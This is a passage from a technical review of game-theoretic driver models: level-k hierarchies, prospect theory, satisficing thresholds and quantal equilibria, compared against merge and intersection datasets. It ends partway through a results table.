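Behavior at every level depends on the level-0 policy. The version in which a level-0 driver treats others as stationary objects goes back at least to *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019). That paper describes this driver as aggressive, because they act as if everyone else will give way, so the level-1 driver is cautious. In *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, the level-0 person is a follower who accommodates whatever the other is about to do, so the level-1 person pushes ahead and the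 level-2 person holds back. In simulations of that model, two people leaving a room got out without a collision or deadlock least often when both were level-1, and most often when one was level-1 and the other level-2.

"Level 2" therefore has no fixed meaning as a description of a driver. A study that finds mostly level-2 drivers may be consistent with one that finds mostly level-1 drivers, if the two start from opposite level-0 policies. Inferring each driver's level may make the reward estimates less sensitive to the choice of level-0 policy, since a driver who yields can be an ordinary level-1 driver in one hierarchy and an ordinary level-2 driver in the other. An analyst who fixes everyone at level 1 loses this advantage. Rerunning the merging experiment with a different level-0 policy would be a useful test of whether the learned weights depend on that choice.

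In *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) call the choice of level-0 policy critical and doubt that human drivers would use only policies as crude as the usual ones. They also worry about the precision parameter, which is convenient for fitting data but lumps together drivers who are indifferent between two actions, drivers torn between different aims, and errors in the model.

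Their own level-0 driver has two modes. In the accommodating mode, the driver waits if some way of waiting meets their personal safety threshold, and otherwise proceeds. The other mode reverses these preferences. A level-1 driver uses the other car's actions so far to rule out safety thresholds that don't fit, then responds to those that remain. This lets drivers learn about each other during an encounter even though their levels stay the same.

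Sarkar and colleagues tested the model on 1,678 real encounters between turning and oncoming vehicles in Canada and Germany. Their level-1 driver matched the recorded behaviour in 51–65% of cases, depending on the country and the type of turn. A standard quantal level-k model, whose level-0 driver chooses whichever action has the best possible outcome, matched it in 18–44%.

The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the scoring was stricter for the standard model, which had to give the recorded behaviour a probability of at least one half. The new model scored a match if any combination of safety thresholds allowed that behaviour. The accommodating level-0 mode alone matched 82–92% of encounters, more than the level-1 driver did, mainly because most turning drivers give way to oncoming traffic. Together, the two level-0 modes could account for every encounter in the data. This means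 they ruled out none of the recorded behaviour, though Sarkar and colleagues see the complete fit as a strength.

### When actions reveal a level

Even with the right level-0 policy, we can infer a driver's level from a recording only if different levels lead to different actions. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) formalize this in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* as the condition that no two levels, up to the greatest depth of interest, choose the same action. They developed the condition for testing language models, but it applies to any player.

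One of their examples is a negotiation in which two people each claim items from a shared pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. The best response to any claim is to claim everything left. If a level-0 player claims some of the items, a level-1 player claims the rest, and a level-2 player claims the same items as the level-0 player. An observer then can't distinguish someone who thinks two steps ahead from someone who doesn't think about the other person at all.

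The crossing game fails in the same way, because at λ = 5 drivers at levels 0 and 2 both go 99% of the time. Zhang and Sarkar show that in any game with a limited set of whole-number choices, behavior must eventually repeat from one level to another, and they design games in which this takes ten levels. An analyst can't redesign a merge, but its trajectories contain more detail than a choice between stopping and going. For example, drivers at two different levels might both yield but start braking at different moments.

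Noise makes repeats less exact, but it also makes the levels harder to tell apart. At λ = 1, a level-2 driver in the crossing game goes 56% of the time and a level-3 driver 47%. A level-2 driver would have to make roughly 160 independent choices before the evidence favoured level 2 over level 3 by ten to one. A five-second merge with an action every half-second contains only ten choices per driver. Behaviour in real merges may differ more between levels, but the smaller the difference, the less reliable the learned levels are.

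Hesitation can also have causes other than shallow reasoning. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) considers two drivers who come to a standstill because each is wrong about which lane the other wants, though both act sensibly given what they believe. The paper's method infers each driver's goal and that driver's estimate of the other's goal. "Level 2" refers to this second layer of inference, not to a number of reasoning steps. The method did better than those that assume drivers know each other's goals, both in mathematical test games and in a simulated city-driving scenario.

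This is a serious alternative to Tian and colleagues' account, which assumes that all drivers know one another's rewards. A driver who gives way too readily could be reasoning only one step ahead, or could be reasoning well but wrong about what the other driver wants. Learning what the other driver wants would correct the overcaution only in the second case. However, the 2025 method's inference problem is provably nonconvex, so a search can get stuck on an answer that isn't the best one.

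### More drivers, continuous driving and changing levels

Researchers have since removed most of the restrictions that Tian and colleagues listed, but usually in models that don't learn rewards from traffic. Some had already modeled larger numbers of vehicles. In the 2019 model of Tian, Li and colleagues, each decision takes more computation as the level and the number of vehicles increase, because every car's level k−1 decision has to be computed first. They therefore computed decisions in advance and trained a fast policy to imitate the results, which let them simulate 30 vehicles on a network of 15 intersections. They set the reward weights by hand and mentioned IRL as a way to calibrate them.

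Neural networks have replaced the grid in several models. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) trained level-k drivers this way and compared them with traffic data. *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes* (2022) extended the approach from a handful of policies to an infinite family. *ReWAM* (September 2026) used level-k reasoning for an automated car surrounded by any number of other road users, because solving for an equilibrium among them all would be too slow to do in real time. It learns from expert demonstrations how road users respond to one another, so it produces policies rather than estimates of each driver's reward.

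Other work infers a driver's hidden state during the encounter. *Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans' Latent States* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents a robot planner that reasons about a person's cognitive limits and possible irrationality as it acts. *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (Dai, Bae and Isele, 2023) applies a similar approach to lane changes in a realistic driving simulator. Both planners need a model of the driver's reward before they start.

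In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) let drivers change level every half-second. They first trained drivers at levels 1 to 3, each in traffic made up of drivers one level lower. They then trained another driver to choose among those three policies based on the nearby cars and the distance to the end of the lane. They simulated a highway merge with 4 to 28 vehicles, taking the road layout and typical speeds from recordings of Interstate 80 in California.

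The fixed-level drivers did badly when their expectations about other drivers were wrong. A level-1 driver crashed in 1.5% of simulated episodes among level-0 drivers, but in 20.7% among other level-1 drivers. In traffic with a mixture of levels, the crash rates were 37.1% at level 1, 3.9% at level 2 and 6.1% at level 3. The driver who could switch levels crashed in 1.5% of episodes.

Köprülü and Yıldız consider the switching driver more realistic. Unlike the others, it trained in mixed traffic, so its lower crash rate is not surprising. Even 1.5% is far above the rate at which people crash while merging. Köprülü and Yıldız chose the rewards themselves and did not compare the drivers' changes of level with anything in the recordings, so the experiment shows that switching is useful, but not that people do it.

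Some evidence from other games suggests that levels are not fixed traits. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, October 2026) classified a substantial share of people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma as level 1 or level 2. Players with more experience or greater cognitive ability tended to reason at higher levels. If the same is true on the road, a commuter may reason more steps ahead at a familiar merge than at a new one, so a level inferred at one site may not apply at another.

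*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to learning a reward together with a changing depth of thought. Depth here is the number of time steps over which a person explicitly adds up rewards, so it concerns planning, not reasoning about others. The method trains several policies that share one reward but look different distances ahead, then fits a "router" that sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation.

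Kim and colleagues used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking in a simulated car. On episodes left out of training, their method's top prediction matched the person's action 64.7% of the time in the crossing task, compared with 54.9% for standard adversarial IRL. In the overtaking task, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. These gains support Tian and colleagues' suspicion that a single fixed depth is too rigid. But the method treats the other vehicles as part of the surroundings, so it can't be used to test whether people also change how far they reason about other drivers.

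There is also no good estimate yet of how common each reasoning level is on real roads. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey from April 2026, still describes calibrating the mix of levels from naturalistic data as a possible way to make simulated traffic more realistic.

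## Drivers who weigh risk unevenly or settle for good enough

A driver in a level-k model may be wrong about what others will do, but still multiplies each outcome's reward by its probability and adds up the results, with some noise in the final choice. People offered gambles often don't choose this way. Some modellers have therefore borrowed a theory from psychology in which people distort probabilities and mind losses more than they enjoy gains. Others assume that drivers accept any manoeuvre that seems safe enough, rather than looking for the best one.

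### Prospect theory at the crossing

The best-known account of how people distort risk is cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). It has three parts:

- Reference point: people see an outcome as a gain or a loss compared with some reference point, such as what they already have.
- Value curve: a gain of x feels like x^α, with α below 1, so each extra point matters a little less. Losses follow a similar curve but count for more.
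- Probability weighting: people act as if a probability p were w(p) = p^c / [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c). When c is below 1, small chances count for more than they should and large ones for less.

The theory is "cumulative" because it weights the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, rather than each outcome's probability separately. With two possible gains, if the better one has probability p, it gets weight w(p) and the worse one gets 1 − w(p).

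Tversky and Kahneman estimated these quantities from 25 graduate students who chose between money gambles and sure sums. The median α was 0.88, losses counted 2.25 times as much as gains, and c was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

Suppose a driver in the crossing game has b = 1 and thinks the other driver is 60% likely to stop. Going is worth 5 × 0.6 = 3 points on average and stopping is worth 2.8, so a driver who maximises expected reward goes. With c = 0.61, the driver treats the 60% chance as 47%. Going then seems worth 2.37 points and stopping 2.42, so the driver stops.

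The same distortion can make a driver bolder. If b is 3 and the other driver is 20% likely to stop, going is worth 1.4 and stopping is worth 1.6. But a driver who weighs that 20% as 26% sees going as slightly better.

An analyst who ignores the distortion will infer the wrong reward. If a driver is equally willing to stop or go when the other driver is 60% likely to stop, the expected-reward formula gives b = 0.67, but allowing for the weighting gives b = 1.11.

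The reference point matters too. The table uses Tversky and Kahneman's estimates to show how likely the other driver must be to stop before a driver with b = 1 will go.

| How the driver judges outcomes | Chance needed before going |
|---|---|
| Expected reward | 50% |
| Probability weighting only | 65% |
| Full theory, reference point 0 | 76% |
| Full theory, reference point 1 | 85% |
| Full theory, reference point 4 | 71% |

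If the reference point is 1, the payoff for stopping while the other driver goes, then a collision counts as a loss and the driver demands better odds before going. Adding the same number to every payoff wouldn't change the choices of a driver who maximizes expected reward. With a reference point, however, the analyst has to decide what payoff drivers treat as normal, and the recordings don't show it.

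The students' numbers may not apply to crashes. Tversky and Kahneman found that their formula worked reasonably well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but warned that people may either greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them. The formula gives a loss with a probability of one in 10,000 a weight of about one in 580, but the experiment did not test probabilities that small.

The students also read the odds on a screen, whereas drivers learn them on the road. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) that people who learned the odds by sampling tended to give rare events too little weight. If drivers do the same, the usual correction adjusts the weight on crashes in the wrong direction.

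Tversky and Kahneman also did not find a general trait of caution. A student's caution about likely gains was almost unrelated to their caution about unlikely losses. A risk parameter fitted to a driver at one junction may therefore not describe the same driver in a different kind of danger.

### Entering a roundabout

The theory has been tested on real traffic at least once. In *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) used 67 pairs of cars from the INTERACTION dataset, each with one car entering a roundabout and one already on it. The entering driver can pass in front or yield. Passing is the riskier choice, because the driver has to brake and give up if the other car doesn't yield.

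The method learns the reward and the attitude to risk separately:

1. Use maximum entropy IRL to learn the reward weights from driving in which the entering driver did not face this decision.
2. With those weights, calculate the best achievable reward for passing successfully, for having to abandon the pass, and for yielding.
3. Estimate the chance that the other driver yields from the difference between the two cars' expected arrival times.
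4. Fit α and c so that the model reproduces the drivers' choices.

If the analyst estimated drivers' reward weights and their attitude to risk from the same decisions, a strong dislike of risk could be mistaken for a high weight on safety. Learning the weights first, from decisions in another setting, limits this error, provided that drivers want the same things in both settings.

The fitted α was 0.98, which makes the value curve almost a straight line. The fitted c was 0.67, close to the students' 0.61. The model predicted 95.45% of decisions correctly, while a rule that only compares arrival times predicted 81.82%. A small neural network scored 97% when one-second clips from the same encounters appeared in both its training and test data, but 65% on encounters it had not seen.

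The fitted c is consistent with drivers distorting probabilities as gamblers do, but the comparison can't establish that they do. Sun and colleagues did not test their own model with the distortion switched off, so the model's advantage over the simple rule may come entirely from the learned rewards. The sample may also have been tiny, since 21 and 18 correct answers out of 22 would give exactly these two percentages.

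The printed formula also wrongly attaches the weight for "the other driver yields" to the case where the other driver doesn't yield. This may be only a misprint, but if the software made the same mistake, the fitted c does not mean what it appears to mean.

Even with the right formula, the estimate of c depends on the chance of yielding assumed in step 3. A driver who believes the other is 60% likely to yield but treats this as 47% behaves just like one who believes 47% and doesn't distort it. If the arrival-time formula overestimates the chance of yielding, the fitted c will show a distortion that isn't there.

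### Prospect theory inside level-k reasoning

A level-k model supplies the missing belief, because a level-k driver's expectations come from the level k−1 policy. In *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, Tian and colleagues combined the two ideas. At each level, they replaced the expected value in the Bellman equation with a prospect-theory value:

Vₖ(s) = max Σ ρ(a′) [R(s, a, a′) + γVₖ(s′)]^α,

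where the maximum runs over the driver's own actions a, the sum runs over the other driver's actions a′, and γ discounts the future. The weight ρ(a′) is the distorted probability of a′ under the level k−1 policy. The precision formula then turns the values into action probabilities, as in the ordinary model.

With ordinary expected values, discounting shrinks the remaining error in each round of the calculation, so repeated rounds are guaranteed to converge. The exponent can undo this shrinking, because x^α is very steep near zero and a small error there can grow from one round to the next.

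Tian and colleagues prove that the values still settle if every reward is at least 1. From there upwards, the slope of x^α is never more than α, so errors keep shrinking. To learn the reward weights, the algorithm also has to calculate how the values change with the weights. The proof that this second calculation settles requires

α γ R_max / R_min^(2−α) < 1,

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards available in one step.

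This is a tight limit. In the experiment, α was 0.7 and the smallest reward, given for a collision, was 1. If the discount factor were 0.9, the largest reward would have to stay below 1.59, so the best step could be worth only 59% more than a collision. A higher minimum relaxes the limit somewhat. With a minimum of 10, the largest reward could be about 31. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm may work outside it, but without the guarantee.

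Keeping all rewards positive also means that nothing counts as a loss when the reference point is zero, so the theory's greater weight on losses has no effect. Rescaling the rewards to satisfy the proof changes how drivers behave in the model, because their choices depend on payoffs relative to the reference point.

In the simulations of two people leaving a room, the distortion made level-1 people more cautious and level-2 people bolder. The simulations set c to 0.5, so a 90% chance counted as 59% and a 10% chance as 20%. Level-1 people expect the other person to give way, but the distortion made them less sure of this, so pairs of level-1 people got out successfully more often than without the distortion. Level-2 people expect the other person to push ahead, but they overrated the small chance that the other person wouldn't, so pairs that included a level-2 person succeeded less often.

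The reward-learning test used 100 synthetic demonstrations in this grid world. The algorithm had to recover c and 25 reward values for each person, as well as the two people's levels, which it identified with 86% and 92% accuracy. The baseline was a leader–follower method that ignores risk attitudes and assumes each person knows the other's path.

| Correlation with the true rewards | Baseline | New method |
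|---|---|---|
| Linear, person 1 | 0.615 | 0.865 |
| Linear, person 2 | 0.462 | 0.893 |
| Linear, average | 0.538 | 0.879 |
| Rank, person 1 | 0.529 | 0.824 |
| Rank, person 2 | 0.471 | 0.763 |

The demonstrations came from the model being fitted, so the result shows only that the algorithm can recover rewards when its assumptions hold. It doesn't show how much the risk attitudes contribute, because the baseline lacked both them and the levels of reasoning. A fairer baseline would have included the levels of reasoning but used ordinary expected rewards.

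The experiment used no driving data, and Tian and colleagues left learning from real drivers to future work. Their later study of recorded merges kept the levels but went back to expected rewards.

### Accepting what is safe enough

In prospect theory, drivers still choose the option with the highest value, even if they calculate that value in unusual ways. The economist Herbert Simon argued, more radically, that people often take an option that meets their standards instead of searching for the best one. He called this satisficing.

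Driving researchers have long had similar ideas. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* describes risk allostasis theory, in which drivers adjust their behaviour to keep the danger they feel near a personal target. According to the survey, models built this way match naturalistic driving better than ones that maximise efficiency. Maximising efficiency is a rather weak baseline, though, since the reward functions in IRL usually include safety and comfort as well as progress.

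*A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) applies satisficing to two interacting drivers. Each driver has a plan, chosen for speed and comfort, and an uncertain belief about where the other car will be over the next few seconds. Together these determine how risky the situation feels to the driver. Each driver keeps to their plan until that risk exceeds their threshold, then looks for a similar plan that brings the risk back down.

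A driver with a high threshold can therefore carry on and leave a more cautious driver to deal with the problem. In this model, both drivers may want the same speed and differ only in when they start to worry. An analyst using a weighted sum might instead conclude that the first driver cares strongly about progress.

In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), Siebinga and colleagues also tested a fuller version on people. They used 990 simulator trials in which nine pairs of people approached a merge from two roads. The participants could accelerate and brake but not steer, and neither driver had right of way. They were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision.

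With thresholds fitted to each person, the model reproduced several features of the behaviour. The simulated drivers collided in 29 trials and the real ones in 28. The average gap between the cars was 4.8 metres in the model and 4.5 metres in the experiment. The model also reproduced pairs in which one person did nearly all the work of avoiding a crash. It was much less accurate for individual gaps, and a few simulated drivers braked to a complete stop, which no real participant did.

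These are good results for a model that doesn't assume an equilibrium or that drivers reason about each other's motives. However, the researchers fitted the thresholds to the same trials they used for the comparison, so the match shows that the model can describe those people's behavior, but not yet that it can predict anyone's. They also didn't compare the model with any other.

Thresholds are also hard to infer. Siebinga and colleagues point out that a single trial shows only whether the driver's threshold was exceeded, and how hard the driver then brakes gives no further information about it. Suppose a driver turns down a two-second gap and accepts a three-second one. If they need a fixed minimum gap, it lies somewhere between two and three seconds, and seeing them accept longer gaps doesn't narrow that range. A weighted-sum model would treat those acceptances as evidence about how much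 the driver values each extra second, but a satisficing driver doesn't value extra seconds beyond the minimum.

### Automata as level-0 drivers

Sarkar and colleagues' 2022 cognitive hierarchy model builds satisficing into level-k reasoning. Each driver has a safety threshold between −1 and 1, and each possible trajectory has a score for safety and one for progress. A driver who reasons about others considers only safety until an option exceeds the threshold, and only progress after that. Unlike a weighted sum, this rule never lets time saved make up for an unsafe manoeuvre, however large the saving.

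The accommodating and non-accommodating level-0 drivers are automata, which switch between a few states according to fixed rules. Each picks at random from the manoeuvres of its preferred kind (waiting or proceeding) that are safe enough, and switches to the other kind only if none are. Neither considers what other drivers want, but both react as the situation changes.

A driver may also switch from one automaton to the other. For example, someone waiting to turn left may lose patience after a while. Sarkar and colleagues do not specify what causes the switch, and they acknowledge that the level-0 model therefore partly describes behaviour rather than predicting it.

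Suppose an accommodating driver waits when the safest way of waiting scores 0.6, but later proceeds when it scores only 0.2, perhaps because the car is now blocking a lane. A level-1 driver can infer that the threshold is above 0.2 and no higher than 0.6. The experiments allowed only five thresholds, spaced 0.5 apart, so this rules out all but 0.5. (The inequalities printed in the paper are reversed, which contradicts its description of the automata.) The level-1 driver repeats this reasoning for the non-accommodating automaton.

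Sarkar and colleagues inferred only the thresholds from drivers' behaviour. They chose the safety and progress scores themselves, so their inference is narrower than IRL.

### Equilibria with some slack

Satisficing can also relax the assumption of equilibrium. Sarkar and colleagues start from a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each driver's strategy remains a best response to the others' from every point in the game onwards, and then let drivers depart from it in one of two ways.

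In a safety-satisficing equilibrium, a driver may choose any action that is at least as safe as their equilibrium action or meets their own safety threshold. If the equilibrium action scores 0.7 for safety and the threshold is 0.3, the driver may choose any action that scores at least 0.3. In a manoeuvre-satisficing equilibrium, drivers only have to choose the same type of manoeuvre as their equilibrium action. If the equilibrium action is to wait, a driver may wait in any way that is better than every way of proceeding. This excludes a rolling stop that would be worse than proceeding.

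Sarkar and colleagues compared the models with how turning drivers and oncoming traffic behaved at a busy Canadian intersection (Waterloo multi-agent dataset) and at German intersections (inD dataset). The table shows the share of encounters that each model matched.

| Model | Waterloo, left turns (1,103) | Waterloo, right turns (311) | inD, left turns (187) | inD, right turns (77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
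| Accommodating automaton | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
| Non-accommodating automaton | 18% | 9% | 8% | 18% |
| Level-1 response to the automata | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Safety-satisficing equilibrium | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |
| Manoeuvre-satisficing equilibrium | 30% | 45% | 22% | 27% |
| Quantal level-k, λ = 1 | 18% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| Quantal level-k, λ = 0.5 | 34% | 43% | 38% | 44% |

Where the safety-satisficing equilibrium matched the recorded behaviour, its average threshold was between −0.84 and −0.94. No action scores below −1, so a driver with a threshold this low will accept almost anything, which makes the match less impressive than it looks. Sarkar and colleagues think most real drivers have moderate thresholds, so they prefer the level-1 model, whose average thresholds ranged from −0.4 to 0.51. Their preference is reasonable, but it rests on an assumption about drivers that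 they did not test with the recordings.

Each encounter matched exactly one of the two automata, so they work well as labels for patient and pushy driving. But predicting an encounter would require knowing beforehand which automaton the driver was following.

At Waterloo, the level-1 model did worse on left turns than on right turns. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to drivers creeping forward impatiently while waiting to turn left, which makes it hard to fit one threshold to the whole encounter. The difference was smaller in the inD data, where the turning cars were still behind the stop line and their drivers had less reason to creep. If impatience lowers a driver's threshold within seconds, a threshold inferred at the start of an encounter may be out of date by the end.

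The models also differed in a simulated emergency where a driver in the wrong lane tries to merge just before an intersection. Level-1 drivers crashed in 5.2% of runs, compared with 0.7% for drivers in a safety-satisficing equilibrium. This is probably because drivers in the equilibrium model know each other's thresholds, so they can't mistake a cautious driver for a bold one. Real drivers don't know these thresholds, so the lower crash rate is a doubtful advantage for a simulator meant to reproduce human mistakes.

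### One number for several kinds of error

Sarkar and colleagues turned to thresholds partly because of their objection that the precision parameter, λ, lumps together different causes of error.

The crossing game shows why the cause matters. Suppose b = 1, the other driver stops 75% of the time, and a driver goes in 62% of encounters. The precision formula fits this perfectly with λ = 1. But there are other explanations:

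- The driver considers both options safe enough and picks one without much thought.
- The driver is in a hurry on some days and not on others.
- The driver always stops for pedestrians, whom the recordings leave out, and they are present in 38% of encounters.

At the first crossing, the analyst would infer the same λ and the same b for all three drivers. Suppose that going first saves more time at another crossing, so that b is 3. With λ still at 1, the formula predicts that each driver will go 88% of the time. But the driver who finds both options acceptable would still go 62% of the time, and so would the one who stops for pedestrians if they are equally common there. The one whose hurry varies might go almost every time.

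Thresholds directly address the first explanation because they specify which options a driver regards as equally acceptable. They don't resolve the other two. A satisficing model that omits pedestrians will also give the wrong explanation for a driver who stops for them, probably by assigning that driver a very high safety threshold.

More recent studies have kept the precision parameter but let it vary. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) estimates six values of it alongside the rewards, one for each combination of two driver roles and three types of interaction. These estimates can show, for example, that drivers changing lanes choose less consistently than those they cut in front of, but not whether the lane changers are more careless, more indifferent or just harder to model.

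*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) lets precision depend on each car's distance from the point where their paths cross, and finds that it changes differently for the two drivers. Drivers may concentrate harder at some distances than at others, but the same pattern would appear if their attention were constant and the model's payoffs described some parts of the approach better than others.

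## Whether real drivers are closer to equilibrium or to limited reasoning

Critics of equilibrium models often cite laboratory experiments in which people, mostly students, play simple but unfamiliar games for money. Drivers, by contrast, negotiate merges and crossings every day. Few studies have compared equilibrium and limited-reasoning models on recordings of real traffic, and one of the most thorough favoured a version of Nash equilibrium.

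### What people do in laboratory games

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) took games in which people behave much as Nash equilibrium predicts and changed the payoffs so that they no longer did.

In one game, two players each name an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower amount, and the player who named the higher one also pays a penalty to the other. If the penalty is 5 cents and you expect the other player to name 300, you do best by naming 299, which earns you 304. But the other player can anticipate this and name 298, and so on down to 180. Both players naming 180 is the only Nash equilibrium, whether the penalty is 5 cents or 180 cents.

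Fifty students each played both versions once. With the 180-cent penalty, nearly 80% named the equilibrium amount. With the 5-cent penalty, about the same share named the maximum, and the average was 280 cents.

A second game, matching pennies, is closer to the crossing game because its equilibrium requires players to randomise. One player chooses Top or Bottom, and the other chooses Left or Right. The first player gets 80 cents for Top–Left or Bottom–Right and 40 cents otherwise, and the second player gets 80 cents whenever the first gets 40. About half the players chose each action, as equilibrium predicts.

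Goeree and Holt then raised the first player's prize for Top–Left to 320 cents. In equilibrium, the first player still chooses Top only half the time, because anything else would give the second player a reason to stop randomising. In the experiment, 96% of first players chose Top. The second players were much closer to equilibrium, with 16% choosing Left compared with a predicted 12.5%.

Two steps of reasoning can explain most of these choices. A player who expects the opponent to choose at random earns more on average from Top, and an opponent who expects Top does best with Right.

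In the mixed equilibrium of the crossing game, too, changing one driver's benefit changes only the other driver's behaviour. If driver 1's benefit from going first rises from 1 to 3, driver 1 goes as often as before, while driver 2 stops in a quarter of encounters instead of half. An analyst who assumes this equilibrium therefore infers each driver's benefit from the other driver's behaviour. In the altered pennies game, an analyst using that method would get the second player's payoffs badly wrong, because they would use those payoffs to explain why the first player nearly always chose Top.

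Goeree and Holt chose their games to produce a contrast, so their results don't show how often Nash equilibrium fails in general. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) pooled data from ten experiments, covering 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and scored it by the probability it assigned to people's choices in the rest, then repeated this with other splits.

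They tested five behavioural models: quantal response equilibrium, level-k, quantal level-k, cognitive hierarchy and noisy introspection. In cognitive hierarchy, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. In noisy introspection, players' guesses about each other become noisier the deeper they reason.

In 82% of the games, at least one person chose an action that no Nash equilibrium uses, so the equilibrium model would give the data zero probability. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added a chance that a player picks at random. The best-fitting value of that chance was well over one half, and even with this change Nash equilibrium predicted worse than all five behavioural models in eight of the ten experiments. Quantal level-k predicted best overall, with an estimated population of 32% level-0, 42% level-1 and 26% level-2 players.

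These results count against exact Nash equilibrium more than against equilibrium in general. Quantal response equilibrium and noisy introspection did better than ordinary level-k and cognitive hierarchy on five datasets and worse on five others, including the pooled one. Players' sensitivity to how much they lose by a mistake seems to matter about as much as their depth of reasoning, and quantal level-k allows for both. The Nash model assumed that a ruinous mistake was as likely as a trivial one.

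### Whether practice leads to equilibrium

Wright and Leyton-Brown limit their advice to games that people play once. They suggest that equilibrium may predict behavior better when players have a chance to learn, though they also cite evidence against this.

An experiment by Monica Capra and colleagues, which Goeree and Holt describe, shows how much people's behavior can depend on the stakes. People repeatedly played the game of naming amounts, with a new random partner each time. The range was now 80 to 200 cents, so the equilibrium was 80.

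| Penalty (cents) | Average amount named in the last three rounds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 195 |
| 10 | 186 |
| 20 | 119 |
| 25 | 138 |
| 50 | 85 |
| 80 | 81 |

With the smallest penalty, people moved further from Nash equilibrium with practice, from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth. With the largest penalties, they ended up almost exactly at equilibrium. Quantal response equilibrium fit the final rounds well because, in that model, people keep making mistakes that lower their payoff only slightly.

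Drivers also encounter a stream of strangers, and a collision is a far worse mistake than yielding unnecessarily, which loses a second or two. If the laboratory pattern carries over, experienced drivers should be close to equilibrium in avoiding collisions but may still hesitate or give way more than they need to.

Drivers also get worse feedback than laboratory players, who can work out from the payoffs what another choice would have earned. A driver who waits never finds out whether the other car would have stopped. Someone who is too cautious at merges can stay that way for years, because waiting always seems to work.

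### Twenty-five models of one intersection

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, compared 25 models on the same recordings of human drivers. They filmed a busy signalised intersection in Waterloo, Canada, by drone at midday and obtained the paths of 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians.

The model sets up a new game every second for each vehicle turning left or right, together with the traffic whose path it might cross. Each driver first chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting for oncoming traffic or making the turn, then a trajectory for the next five seconds. The reward is a weighted sum of distance from other vehicles, respect for pedestrians' right of way, and progress.

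The models fall into three families, which differ in how drivers choose a manoeuvre:

- Level-0 drivers only (ten models): a maxmax driver chooses the action with the best possible outcome, and a maxmin driver the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the crossing game with b = 1, going can earn 5 or 0 and stopping can earn 4 or 1, so the maxmax driver goes and the maxmin driver stops.
- A mixed population (ten models): some drivers are level-0 and the rest are level-1.
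- Nash equilibrium with quantal errors (five models): drivers usually choose an equilibrium action, and the more a mistake would cost them, the less often they make it.

All three families use a precision parameter, λ. In the crossing game with λ = 1, the maxmax driver goes 73% of the time and the maxmin driver goes 27% of the time.

In the mixed population, the probability of action a is

P(a) = αP₀(a) + (1 − α)P₁(a),

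where α is the share of level-0 drivers, and P₀ and P₁ are the choice probabilities at each level. Level-1 drivers respond noisily themselves but assume that level-0 drivers make no mistakes. If level-0 drivers are maxmax, a level-1 driver in the crossing game is sure that the other will go, and so goes only 27% of the time at λ = 1. The fitted share was 0.52. The paper's equation treats this as the share of level-0 drivers and its results section as the share of level-1 drivers, but it is about half either way.

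For Nash equilibrium with quantal errors, the formula is

P(a) ∝ exp(−λ × loss(a)),

where loss(a) is the reward a driver gives up by choosing a instead of the equilibrium action, if everyone else keeps to the equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the formula uses whichever makes the loss smallest. Drivers in this model make mistakes but don't expect them from others, whereas in a quantal response equilibrium they do. Sarkar and Czarnecki considered only equilibria without randomisation, and checked that every game had at least one.

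Even the Nash drivers reason strategically only about manoeuvres. There are too many trajectories to consider them all, so Sarkar and Czarnecki assumed that drivers consider only a sample for each manoeuvre and choose among them by maxmax or maxmin. They tried three ways of picking the sample. The simplest uses one typical trajectory along the middle of the lane. Bounds sampling adds extreme trajectories, at the edges of the lane and at the highest and lowest speeds the manoeuvre allows. Gaussian sampling adds random variations on the typical trajectory.

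The two Nash models with bounds sampling fitted best, scoring −264 and −268 (lower is better) on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. One of them also had the highest average precision, 190.8, meaning the drivers' real manoeuvres came closest to the ones it recommended.

Sarkar and Czarnecki also fitted the models to three quarters of the data and predicted the rest, using 30 random splits. Nash models again did better than the others, except when drivers considered only one trajectory per manoeuvre. In that case, the Nash model had the worst predictive accuracy of all 25 models. A likely reason is that finding an equilibrium requires every driver's payoffs, whereas a maxmin driver's choice depends only on their own, so a crude estimate for one driver can change the Nash model's predictions for all of them.

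The situation affected precision more than the choice of model did. The table gives the average precision in six situations for the worst and best of the 25 models.

| Situation | Lowest precision | Highest precision | Family of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
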